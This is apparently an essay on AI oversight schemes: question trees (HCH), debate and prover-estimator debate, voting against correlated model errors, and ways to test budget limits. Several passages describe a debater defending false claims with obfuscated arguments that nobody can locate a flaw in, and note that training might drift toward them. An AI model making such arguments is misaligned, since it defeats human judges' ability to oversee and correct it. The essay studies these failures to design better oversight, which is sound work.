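In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a much shorter task on which this method fails. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces on a single row must swap places, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves with *n* pieces of each colour. Pushkin and Abbé gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy, used a separate call for each move and required a lead of three votes.

| Pieces of each colour | Moves | Solved with voting, % | Solved with LEAD, % |
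|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76 | 100 |
| 12 | 168 | 16 | 56 |
| 13 | 195 | 0 | 76 |

Most moves had an error rate close to zero, but for a few it was above 50 per cent. A typical mistake was to lose a piece when copying out a long row of identical ones. When *e* is above one half, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. If a million-step task contained one such move, a pilot on 10,000 random moves would have a 1 per cent chance of including it.

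LEAD accepts a move if every initial vote agrees. Otherwise it asks the model to plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then takes votes on what each plan does at the disputed move. At 13 pieces, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. On the largest puzzles, the initial votes from some models all agreed on a wrong move so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of initial votes to 70.

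*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes voting for business software, assumes that errors are independent because each call uses a different random seed and sampling temperature. The checkers results show that this isn't enough, because repeated samples made the same mistake. Different models struggled with largely different moves, so a panel of several models may do better than repeated calls to one.

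A simple model in *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) helps to estimate the cost of shared errors. With probability *ρ*, all the workers on a question are right or wrong together, and otherwise they err independently. A majority of three is then wrong with probability

ρe + (1 − ρ)(3e² − 2e³).

With *e* = 2 per cent and *ρ* = 0.2, the 53-call tree is right 77 per cent of the time instead of 94. Further votes reduce only the second term, so they cannot raise the tree's accuracy above 81 per cent.

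*Universality and security amplification* makes a related distinction about workers' motives. If one copy of a well-meaning person has a destructive urge on one day in a million, the other copies can outvote it, but they can't if the situation causes every copy to fail.

### Reliable computation from unreliable parts

The theory behind such voting goes back to von Neumann's lectures at the California Institute of Technology. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) treated error as an essential part of computation and looked for designs that could work despite it. One of his basic components, the majority organ, returns the value shared by at least two of its three inputs, but can itself fail.

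In a question tree, a worker could do this job by comparing the yes-or-no answers of three separate subtrees. If each answer is wrong with probability *η* and the worker reports the opposite of the majority with probability *e*, her report is wrong with probability

η′ = e + (1 − 2e)(3η² − 2η³).

Repeating this at every level brings the error rate to a fixed value, where it stays however deep the tree grows. That value is 2.1 per cent for *e* = 2 per cent, 14.6 per cent for *e* = 10 per cent and 31 per cent for *e* = 15 per cent. Once *e* reaches one sixth, the error rate drifts towards 50 per cent, which is no better than a coin toss. A useful tree also has to combine answers to different questions between votes, which adds errors, so when *e* is close to one sixth, each step needs several rounds of voting.

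Below such a threshold, a circuit of *N* gates has a reliable version whose size grows at most in proportion to *N* log *N*. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018) summarises von Neumann's result as showing that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero. A tree can't achieve this if a single worker writes the final answer, because her own error rate remains, so the root needs several workers too.

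Question trees have two advantages over von Neumann's machines. A program can count votes almost perfectly, which raises the limit on independent errors from one sixth to one half. Text in a workspace also stays as the worker left it, whereas stored information decays in the machines that Gács (1986) studied, so many components have to maintain it in parallel.

The number of extra votes is modest only when the workers' error rate is well below the limit. At an error rate of 40 per cent, the 53-call tree needs a lead of 16 votes on each call to be right 90 per cent of the time. That takes about 80 votes per call, or more than 4,000 in total. Von Neumann had a similar difficulty with the brain. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required neurons more reliable than he could expect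 real ones to be.

Workers' answers also have to be comparable. One worker may split 351 × 5,019 into 300, 50 and 1 times 5,019, while another splits it into 351 × 5,000 and 351 × 19. A program that looks for matching answers would count this as a disagreement, although both are right. In their multiplication test, Meyerson and colleagues used further calls to choose among the proposed splits. This adds calls, and it works only if the model chooses a good split more often than a bad one.

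## Where the comparison with complexity classes fails for real workers

Voting makes real workers more like the error-free workers in the theorems, but they would still differ even if they never made a mistake. The time they have doesn't grow with the length of the question, and they may never think of the subquestion that would solve it. Each difference undermines only some of the theorems.

### Growth and size

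Complexity classes describe how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its length, while an experiment uses questions of roughly one length. In the comments under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Shah gave the example of being able to solve any SAT problem with fewer than ten conditions but not being able to multiply a trillion numbers, even though SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP and multiplication is in P.

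A problem's complexity class doesn't determine how long a particular instance takes a real worker. Small SAT problems can be very easy, even though SAT is NP-complete. If each condition involves three different variables, each rules out only one in eight of the possible assignments. Seven conditions therefore rule out at most seven eighths, so some assignment always meets them all. Multiplication takes only polynomial time, but a person multiplying a trillion numbers at one per second would need about 32,000 years.

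A question tree could help with a similar task, adding a trillion numbers. If each question has two subquestions, a tree of depth 40 has enough workers on its last level to take one number each. If the numbers have ten digits, no sum has more than 22 digits, so every answer fits into a message. The tree gains nothing in complexity theory, because addition is in P, but no single person could do the work. The same tree couldn't multiply the numbers, because the product could have ten trillion digits. The workers in the theorems would have room for it, since their workspaces grow with the input.

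Another commenter pointed out that a problem can be in P without anyone knowing a method for it. If an AI system invents the first good way to estimate a wind turbine's efficiency from its design, it gives people an ability they lacked, even though the problem was already in P.

Shah defends the results by saying they were always meant as analogies. Shah expects real debates to narrow disagreements much as happens in the PSPACE proof for debate. Shah finds Hubinger's proofs less convincing because they rely on simulating Turing machines, which nobody expects a real system to do. Hubinger replied that the proofs are something like analogies, useful for getting a sense of how powerful each proposal is in theory.

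Geoffrey Irving gives another reason to care about complexity classes. People are unreliable judges, and a scheme that reaches a higher class should, other things being equal, help them more in noticing problems with an AI system. This is a plausible reason to compare schemes with each other, but it can't be used to predict what an experimenter will achieve with 320 calls.

### Can a machine play optimally?

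Another commenter used the theorems to argue that nobody can build an optimal model trained by debate or amplification, because it would solve problems outside P, which no machine people can build could do. The safety arguments for these schemes are about optimal models, so on this view they don't show that any model people could actually train would be safe. The commenter's argument assumes that P is smaller than PSPACE.

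Shah objected that P stands for whatever the human can do, so the first premise becomes the much less plausible claim that nobody can build a machine that solves problems the human can't. The commenter had read P literally, as the set of problems that humans can solve. Shah answered that this reading and the first premise would together imply the same claim, so one of the two must be rejected.

A third participant noted that ordinary computers routinely run algorithms for problems outside P, though these algorithms become impractically slow as the input grows. A debater can play the formula game perfectly by brute force with 20 variables, but with 100 it has to rely on shortcuts that may fail.

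Hubinger accepted that arguments about optimal models don't automatically carry over to real ones, but didn't think this was necessarily bad news. It means researchers need guarantees that hold when models aren't optimal. Without optimal play, Hubinger's post puts debate at NP instead of PSPACE, because the human can rely only on what they can check themselves.

### Good subquestions that nobody finds

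In a series of posts on factored cognition, Rafael Harth used an idealised form of debate to explain precisely why finding good subquestions is harder in HCH. The first debater gives an answer and an explanation, which is a list of statements that together imply the answer. One of the statements is that the others imply the answer. The second debater chooses any statement, and the first either explains it in the same way or stops. When the first debater stops, the judge tries to verify the last statement chosen.

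Harth rates each statement by how difficult it is for the particular judge to verify. The judge has to verify only the last statement, so the whole debate is as difficult as that statement. Harth assumes that the debaters can search through all explanations, so the honest debater can win if there is an explanation in which every branch ends in something the judge can verify. But the worker in HCH doesn't know the answer yet and has to find an explanation herself.

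In one of Harth's exercises, a worker can look at 100 randomly chosen explanations and succeeds if one of them is easy enough. If only one of 10,000 possible explanations is easy, she finds it 1 per cent of the time, while the ideal debater always finds it.

To prove that there are infinitely many primes, it helps to show that any finite set of primes can be used to construct a prime outside the set. For example, multiplying 2, 3 and 5 and adding 1 gives 31, a new prime. A judge can follow this step once someone has stated it, but a worker who doesn't know the proof might never think to ask for it.

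Harth also doubts that workers in HCH have enough time to improve their questions. People who think about a problem for years alternate between asking and answering, and each answer helps them ask something better. In Harth's simple model, every answer increases a worker's progress by a fraction *c* of what she already has, so after *t* questions her progress is

f(t) = (1 + c)^t.

If *c* is 10 per cent and a worker in HCH has time for 50 questions, her progress grows by a factor of 117. A person thinking alone may gain only a thousandth as much from each question, because he has to answer it himself in a few seconds. He catches up after about 48,000 questions, and he can ask millions over a lifetime. The worker in HCH has to stop after 50, so some questions remain out of her reach even if every answer she receives is perfect.

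The limit of 50 applies to people with a fixed amount of time, and not to the workers in the theorems.

A worker could also ask someone else to choose her next question. Harth doubts that this helps, because a good next question usually depends on the answers so far. If finding the right questions is about as hard as solving the problem, the workers she asks are no better off than she is.

Shah's reply, that an enormous tree could use something closer to brute force, answers the exercise with 10,000 explanations. The tree of 10,101 people in Ought's thought experiment, which has depth 2 and 100 subquestions per question, is large enough. Its last level has 10,000 workers, who can cover a million explanations if each looks at 100.

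Brute force becomes impractical when the explanation depends on a series of choices and workers can't tell when they have made a wrong one. With 100 options per choice, *k* choices allow 100^*k* combinations. A billion workers who examine 100 combinations each can cover five choices, and Shah's tree of 10^30 workers can cover 16. A tree of that size would help with many problems, but each further choice requires 100 times as many workers.

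Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Harth concludes that HCH would not be superintelligent, except by brute force, which Harth doesn't count because the purpose of splitting a question is to make it less complex. Harth also gave 85 per cent odds that Ought would not manage the equivalent of getting people new to a subject, with at most 30 minutes each, to solve a textbook's hardest exercise. Shah also didn't expect a small group to do this without additional tricks such as saved answers or automated splitting, so a failure would be consistent with both views of HCH.

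### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

Debate is supposed to solve the problem of finding good subquestions, but it requires the honest debater to find the flaw in a false argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving give an example in which this works. One AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, and the author defends the function by tracing through it. The reviewer disputes a single library call, the author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system uses a different version. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

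Suppose that Alice claims a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Much of today's encryption relies on such factors being hard to find. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges, all equally likely to contain it, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Nine of these ten claims are true.

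Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of being right, and Alice then splits the range he picked into ten more. After three levels, his chance of having guessed right each time is one in 1,000. If he picks a range with no factor, every further claim Alice makes about it is true and she wins. Alice doesn't need to know where the factor is either. In the theorem that debate reaches PSPACE, Bob has unlimited computing power and finds the factor at once.

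Obfuscated arguments emerged in debate experiments with paid contractors, although nobody had set out to produce them (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). According to Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), this suggests that training could drift towards such arguments in some settings.

An earlier remedy was to make Alice write out the complete argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the number of human judgements then stays constant, however long the computation. The honest debater's work also stays limited, even if the opponent does far more. But Alice can use only arguments short enough to write out. In the prime number example, she would have to list more divisions than any computer could perform, so she couldn't make the argument. In the programming example, she would have to document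 every piece of the code in advance, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

Prover-estimator debate keeps the splitting but changes Bob's job:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that subclaim.

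Bob no longer has to find the false claim. In the example, he can give each of the ten claims a 90 per cent probability. This means he expects one to be false, so his estimates don't support Alice's conclusion.

Alice now has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. Suppose that she scores the difference between the truth, counted as 1 or 0, and Bob's estimate. If she picks a range at random and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of

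0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" gives the same average. She could do better only if she knew something about where the factor was. A flaw that neither side can locate now counts against her.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. This requires Alice's strategy to be fixed, so they analyse a game in which she commits to a strategy and Bob responds. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, Bob still needs more computation as the tree gets deeper or branches more, and the amount also depends on factors such as the desired error. Whether all of these factors are necessary is an open problem.

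### The price of letting Bob be unsure

Bob can also use low estimates against a true claim. Suppose Alice's conclusion needs 100 subclaims, all true, and Bob gives each a probability of 99 per cent. He expects one to be false, which is enough to reject the conclusion. Alice can show only that each estimate is one percentage point too low.

In the argument from social science, by comparison, 66 of 99 papers support an assumption, and small doubts about each claim don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If Bob gives each of the 66 claims a probability of 99 per cent, he still expects about 65 of them to be true, which is a clear majority.

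Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the second kind of argument stable. Stability requires that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the truth of the main claim. If an honest Alice can split her claim in a stable way into subclaims she can solve, she wins against any Bob. She needs only one such split, even if every other split is unstable.

An honest Bob wins on average against a false claim whether or not the argument is stable. But Alice loses if she has only unstable arguments for a true claim, because nothing in the protocol distinguishes her from a liar whose argument is equally unstable. The protocol therefore needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this condition is reasonable when the judges are people, because a conclusion that depends precisely on many imprecise judgements deserves suspicion.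 That is a good reason to distrust a long chain of opinions about a film, but it gives little reason to reject a long calculation whose steps a program can check exactly.

The guarantee has already been corrected once. An early version of the paper defined stability by conditional probabilities (the probability of a subclaim given what is known about others), which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

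The protocol also covers fewer problems than PSPACE. The main results concern questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that an algorithm can check with the help of human judgement. Bob also can't make counterarguments, which the original form of debate allowed. UK AISI asks whether researchers could restore them without bringing back obfuscated arguments.

### Judges whose rules nobody knows

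The theorems replace the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody can write down the algorithm a person uses to decide whether a film review is favourable. Irving therefore wants results about debate to relativise, in the complexity theorists' sense that they hold even when human judgement is a black box that only answers questions.

The requirement rules out some famous theorems that would otherwise make debate look unnecessary. One of them, IP = PSPACE, concerns a single powerful prover who answers a judge's random questions, with no opponent. The prover can convince the judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, and almost certainly can't convince her of a wrong one.

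The proof works by turning logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "*x* or *y*" becomes

x + y − xy.

The expression *x* + *y* − *xy* gives 1 when at least one of *x* and *y* is 1, and 0 when both are 0. It also gives −7 when *x* is 3 and *y* is 5, although 3 and 5 are not truth values. The judge catches a lying prover by asking about randomly chosen values like these. A false formula for the whole calculation may agree with the true one at a few points, but it will almost certainly differ at a random point.

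Human judgement doesn't extend to truth values other than true and false. A person can say whether a reviewer liked a film if the acting was good, or if it was bad, but not if "the acting was good" had the truth value 3. If the calculation includes the person's judgement, the judge has no formula to test. For a typical black box, a single prover can't convince the judge of everything in PSPACE.

The same obstacle affects two cooperating provers who can't talk to each other. Without black boxes, they reach NEXP, the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proof of "yes" in exponential time. The obstacle also affects the PCP theorem, which concerns proofs that a judge can check by reading a few randomly chosen bits.

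Making the provers compete solves the problem for debate. Alice and Bob can follow their disagreement down to one question for the human, and the judge doesn't need to know how the human reached the answer. Two competing provers can even reach NEXP when the human is a black box, if both provers and the judge can question either prover separately. Barnes and Christiano proposed this kind of cross-examination in 2020. It assumes that the two sides play optimally against each other, a much stronger assumption than the theorem about cooperating provers needs.

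*How to Avoid Debate* questions whether competition is realistic, since debate assumes that the two AI models are equally capable and that one is truthful. It develops single-prover proofs for computations that consult human judgement or an external source such as the web. The general theorem is false for a typical black box, so no such proof system can cover all of PSPACE without a further assumption about the judgement.

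The results about question trees also pass Irving's test, because one algorithm can still carry out all the calls on a path or in a small tree if it may ask the same person the same questions. One proof that trees of polynomial depth can solve everything in PSPACE repeatedly halves a machine's run. It still holds, because a single step of the run can be "ask the person". The proof that starts by translating the problem into a formula would need changes, since an ordinary formula can't contain a person's judgement.

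Pointers don't cause a problem here either. Irving explains that the judge's work stays within a fixed polynomial in the version of debate with pointers and two competing provers. A malicious prover also can't force an honest one to do much more work than an honest debate would take.

The limit on how much the judge reads is harder to apply to real workers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduced her reading to O(log *n*) bits by having her check a single step of a known computation. If the disputed step is a question to a person, that person has to read the whole question. A single human judgement may still be enough, but it could require reading a page instead of a few bits.

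A black-box theorem also doesn't guarantee that the human judgements are correct. As Irving writes, the complexity models of debate assume a procedure that consults a human many times and would give a good result if someone ran it in full. Debate reaches the same result with less work. If people are systematically wrong about some kind of question, an optimal debate will reproduce their mistake.

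### Knowledge that doesn't fit into a message

In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Beth Barnes illustrated HCH with the question of where to go on holiday. The subquestions might include which climates the person likes, what flights cost and whether their passport is ready. In HCH, a copy of the same person gets the question about climates and already knows the answer. In an experiment, someone would have to realise that the volunteer needed this information and provide it.

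Even copies have to put everything they learn into text, which Harth calls the translation problem. If a subtree spends 1,000 hours on a question, the worker above it gets a message, not 1,000 hours of experience. The workers below her may leave out what she most needs because they can't see the larger question. For example, Harth's idealised debate began as little more than a footnote and became central to the posts. In a tree, the worker who thought of it might have answered her own question without mentioning the idea.

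John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks large organisations work badly because people rarely find a way to divide a problem so that each part can proceed with little knowledge of the others. He calls the interfaces between such parts a scarce resource, and thinks HCH would have the same trouble. Even when a manager at a software company explains the whole problem in reasonable detail, without dividing it, the programmers often solve the wrong one.

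More workers don't necessarily help, because someone has to judge their answers. A person who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud probably can't tell which other worker could choose the expert for her. Wentworth concludes that some mental work can't be delegated, however large the tree.

Some answers might also spread because they are persuasive. In Wentworth's example, a worker far down the tree ignores her question and replies with a convincing-sounding argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Her parent in the tree passes the message up, and so does the worker above. Even if every worker is honest, an enormous tree can produce many such messages, and the ones that reach the root are those that workers found hardest to ignore.

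### Do copies make a better bureaucracy?

Wei Dai objected that Wentworth relied too much on experience with existing institutions. Economists attribute many organisational failures to the different interests of members, who may distort information to get more credit or money. The workers in HCH all want the same thing, and their labour is free. Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH too, but wanted to know why these two advantages would not be enough.

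Wentworth answered from experience that people at start-ups of about 20 mostly shared a goal but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where people trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating which activities were safe. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and the negotiations mostly stopped. The price let each person see how much a risk affected the others, which they had struggled to work out by talking even though nobody was cheating.

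These cases support Wentworth's claim that shared goals aren't enough, but the house also found a solution. A defender of HCH argued that a tree could find one too, by spending more than 99 per cent of its effort on avoiding mistakes. The root worker could send the whole question to many teams that try different approaches and criticise each other's work, much as scientists do. On this view, Wentworth has shown that HCH would be inefficient but not that it would give wrong answers.

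Wentworth replied that the people would first have to know which precautions to take. If a team overlooks an important question, someone who doesn't already know the question won't notice the omission by watching the tree at work. Wentworth therefore wanted a list of everything the workers have to do before anyone relied on the scheme. The defender answered that if anyone could write a complete list, the scheme probably wouldn't need human workers.

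William Saunders had earlier described something close to such a list. The usual picture of HCH has a worker, Bob, who is hired online, gets a question and does what seems sensible. Saunders thought this left out an important part of why HCH might be safe, which is that a research team could write a manual on how to split questions, test it on many people and monitor how well Bob follows it. In an extreme version, the team writes down 100 million possible questions, the subquestions for each, and a small program to combine the answers. The worker then only has to look up the question in a table.

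A manual helps with one cause of misunderstanding. When a commenter worried that meanings would shift as messages passed from person to person, Saunders suggested that the manual could define terms and give examples. Bob can still use his judgement, for instance to answer a question that isn't in the table because it has a typing error.

But the manual is limited by what its writers can foresee. Wei Dai pointed out that people liked Christiano's approach partly because it might handle problems that researchers had not anticipated. If Bob only follows rules, the researchers have to anticipate those problems again. Saunders partly agreed, and suggested covering more mistakes by adding variants of each question and perhaps 1,000 checks that flag when something has gone wrong.

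Every proof that a tree reaches a high complexity class includes instructions for the workers, such as the rule for removing quantifiers in the formula tree. Workers can follow these instructions without insight, and everything they need to know fits into the question. The proofs therefore apply most directly to tasks for which someone can write such instructions. Nobody can write them for a task such as research, so Wentworth's objections apply directly to the scheme there, and no theorem about PSPACE resolves them.

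### What the theorems still establish

Upper bounds apply to real workers better than claims about what a tree can solve. If an ideal tree with certain limits can't solve a problem, workers who choose worse subquestions or leave things out of their messages can't solve it reliably under the same limits.

| Where real workers differ | Conclusions that no longer follow | Conclusions that survive |
|---|---|---|
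| Questions and workers' time have a fixed size | That a tree in a higher class will do better in an experiment | Exact counts for a given size, such as 2,097,151 questions for a full formula tree with 20 variables |
| Workers don't find good subquestions | That HCH solves a problem because a good way to split it exists | Results for tasks with a known way to split questions; debate results, if the debaters can find one |
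| Debaters can't locate a flaw | That debate gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE | Guarantees for arguments written out in full; in prover-estimator debate, rejection of false claims on average and acceptance of true ones with stable arguments |
| Nobody knows the rules behind a person's judgement | IP = PSPACE, the theorem about two cooperating provers, and the PCP theorem | Depth and total-call results for question trees; debate between competing provers |
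| Workers can't put everything they know into a message | That a tree of brief workers can replace one person who thinks for a long time | Results for tasks in which each question contains everything its worker needs |

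## Checking whether the limits decided the result

When a tree gives a wrong answer, its workers may have been unable to split the question into pieces they could handle, or they may have run out of calls. Ought believed that workers in its Mosaic sessions could have solved many or all of the reading questions with more time, but an hour-long session couldn't show whether that was true. An experimenter can distinguish the two causes by logging the branches that hit a limit, reopening some of them with more budget, giving others to oracle participants, and then varying one limit at a time.

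### Log which limit stopped each branch

For every branch, the program should record how many calls it used and why it ended. *Done, But Not Sure*, a 2026 test of agents in simulated environments, separates three endings: the agent reports that it has finished, runs out of steps, or makes too many invalid actions. A question tree needs separate codes for the depth limit, the branching limit, the branch's budget, the tree's total, and the time or text limit on a single call. Every worker on the last level reaches the depth limit, so that code is useful only if the worker also notes whether she wanted to ask another question.

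The log should also mark answers that a worker gave only because she had to. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours and 5 million tokens to label millions of items. When either budget ran out, the program stopped the run and filled any gaps with uninformative answers, such as random labels. This is a fair way to score unfinished work, but the score alone doesn't show whether an agent ran out of budget or answered badly.

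Hitting a limit doesn't prove that the limit caused the failure. *DetourBench* (2026) gives agents a budget of 1.5 times the fewest actions needed to solve a task, and 95 of 99 failed runs used it up. Repeated and invalid actions made up only 7.6 per cent of the steps, but nobody varied the multiplier, so it's unclear whether a few more actions would have been enough or the agents would have kept searching in vain. In *Proof of Time* (2026), runs hit the message limit mostly on the hardest tasks, so comparing trees that hit a limit with trees that didn't partly compares hard questions with easy ones.

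A run with many calls may be correct or incorrect. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder made about 500 sub-calls on average in its correct OOLONG runs, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B tended to make more sub-calls in its incorrect runs than in its correct ones. A cap based on one model's call counts could therefore cut off another model's correct runs.

### Reopen a sample with more budget

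The experimenter should randomly sample branches stopped by each kind of limit, because hand-picked branches tend to be the promising ones. Continuing a branch from where it stopped saves calls, but a worker who had chosen a wrong approach will still be following it. It is a cleaner test to run each branch twice from the start, once with the old allowance and once with double. The run with the old allowance shows how many branches succeed on a second attempt by luck. Workers also have to know about the extra calls, since Liu and colleagues found that web-search agents gained little from a larger budget they couldn't see.

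*EpiBench* (2026), a test of agents that research questions over several turns, varied only the maximum number of tool calls. Raising it from 5 to 10 improved success, and far fewer runs ended at the limit. Raising it to 15 changed little, so most of the remaining failures had other causes, such as not connecting pieces of evidence. In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026), four attempts at hard programming tasks still failed with a higher cap on turns, and the agents finished without using the extra turns. Four runs are too few to rule out a benefit for other tasks.

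The experimenter should look at final answers as well as the kinds of failure. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* reports a 2026 experiment on agents that search a memory, in which runs that had made exactly two searches got a second attempt with a higher step limit. With Qwen3-8B, most of the failures moved from one category to another. Wrong answers within the search budget fell from 38.48 to 9.55 per cent of all runs, while runs that exceeded the budget rose from 0 to 37.65 per cent, and overall success rose by only 1.71 percentage points.

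### Give other branches to an oracle

If a branch still fails with more budget, an oracle participant can answer its subquestion directly. The rest of the tree then continues as before.

| Root answer after more budget | Root answer after the oracle's reply | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Not needed | The limit |
| Wrong | Right | Workers can't answer this subquestion, even with the larger budget |
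| Wrong | Wrong | A bad split, a mistake in combining answers, or another branch |

The oracle has to keep to the usual answer length and answer only the subquestion. Otherwise, someone who has read all the material may add a hint about the root question, which would make the tree seem to work better than it does. Oracle answers should also replace some branches that did not hit a limit. If those replacements fix just as many trees, the limit was probably not the main problem.

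METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar repair when it tested GPT-4o. In some failed runs, the model had jumped to a conclusion that its reasoning didn't support. METR resampled each such action until the model produced one without this fault, then let the run continue. Four of ten failed runs then succeeded. Because METR repaired only failed runs, the success rate could not fall, so the result is better evidence of where those runs went wrong than of how well the model would do on new tasks.

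### Change one limit at a time

The first three steps suggest which limit decided the result, and the last step tests this on the full set of questions. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) states that the experimenter in such a test must choose the budget levels in advance and use the same tasks, model, tools, data and scoring at every level.

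Depth is the hardest limit to vary alone, because a deeper tree normally uses more calls. In the film-review experiment, Ought collected 4.5 times as many judgments at depth 2 as at depth 1, so even a clear advantage for depth 2 could have come from the extra judgments alone. To isolate the effect of depth, Ought would have needed about 32 judgments per tree at depth 1 instead of seven.

### Compare at equal cost

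Two systems can match on one measure of resource use and differ on another. When Wang raised DeepSeek's depth limit from 1 to 2 on the retrieval task, the average number of tokens fell from 25,200 to 20,100 while the time per question almost quadrupled. In *At Equal Inference Cost*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) allowed the same number of model calls for improving a single agent's prompts as for improving a three-role team's. The finished team made 32.2 calls per task, compared with 18.0 for the single agent. It solved 76.9 per cent of 134 household tasks and the single agent solved 75.4 per cent, a difference of two tasks. The paper reports calls during the search for prompts, calls per task and tokens separately, so readers can compare the systems in the unit they care about.

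It is often impossible to give a tree and its alternative exactly equal resources, but *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a rule that doesn't require it. A comparison can show that the tree has an advantage only if the alternative used at least as much of the chosen resource. It can show that the tree has no advantage if the alternative did equally well with no more of that resource. Suppose a tree uses 60 calls and a single worker gets the time that 40 calls would take. If the tree does better, its extra 20 calls may explain the result, but if the worker does equally well, the tree has no advantage.

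Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this check to published results for groups of communicating models. In 123 comparisons, the group beat a single model that answered once. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and combine the answers, usually by a vote. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the share may be lower in the wider literature. The number of calls can also understate how many tokens communication uses. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test, five copies of a model debated for three rounds. This took 15 calls but used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers, because the copies had to read each other's messages.

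A test should also compare the tree with one worker who has the same total time. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave several arrangements the same limit on thinking tokens. In one, which resembles a tree of depth 1, a planner hands out subtasks and another call combines the results. In another, workers handle the steps in sequence.

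| Limit on thinking tokens | One model, % correct | Parallel subtasks, % correct | Workers in sequence, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 36.9 | 37.9 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 39.9 | 38.7 |

These are averages over four models and two sets of questions. Tran and Kiela argue that the single model has an advantage because messages between workers can only contain information already in the full context. Their argument assumes that a model uses its whole context well. When they replaced 70 per cent of the context with random tokens, workers in sequence did better than one model. The single model's advantage is therefore weak evidence about trees meant to handle more text than one worker can read.

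The tree and the chain of workers in sequence get the same number of calls, so comparing them separates the benefit of branching from the benefit of more work. If the chain does as well, the extra calls probably mattered more than the branching. With human participants, the experimenter should also ask some of them to solve similar problems alone. Some of Ought's Relay players could not have solved such problems alone.

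If one worker can read all the evidence, giving it all to her also shows whether the question is hard in itself. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small language model different sets of clues, and the clues they had in common pointed to a wrong answer. After debating, the copies were right 18.2 per cent of the time, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. One copy with all the clues used far fewer tokens and was right 92.5 per cent of the time, so the questions were easy for this model when the evidence was not divided.

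### Work out what the sample can detect

A small experiment can miss a real effect of depth or find one that isn't there. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of questions needed to tell accuracy *p*₁ from accuracy *p*₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁ + v₂ − 2ρ√(v₁v₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *v*₁ = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) and *v*₂ = *p*₂(1 − *p*₂). The number 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80 per cent. The correlation *ρ* is zero if each depth has its own questions. If both depths use the same questions, *ρ* is usually positive, because a question that is hard at one depth tends to be hard at the other.

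| Accuracies to tell apart | Separate questions, number per depth | Same questions, *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% and 69% | 2,166 | 1,084 |
| 65% and 75% | 326 | 164 |
| 65% and 85% | 70 | 37 |

The first row gives the accuracies Ought found at its depths 1 and 2. With 49 trees and *ρ* = 0.5, Ought could reliably have detected a rise from 65 per cent only if accuracy reached about 83 per cent. More judgments on the same 49 trees make each verdict more consistent but don't add reviews.

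Using the same questions takes no extra work, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends it. On public rankings of language models, Kotawala found that it reduced the number of questions required by a median factor of 2.15. Some popular calculators give a number per group, which users then mistakenly multiply by 1 − *ρ*. For accuracies of 65 and 60 per cent and *ρ* = 0.3, this gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

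Large effects can be detected with fewer questions. In Wang's retrieval test, DeepSeek answered 20 of 20 questions correctly without recursion and 14 of 20 at depth 2. Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.02, meaning that two equally good systems would differ by at least this much about one time in 50. A test that accounts for both settings using the same questions gives *p* = 0.03. But this is the largest fall among several comparisons, and it comes from a single run. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 lowered the score from 17 to 14, for which Fisher's test gives *p* = 0.45.

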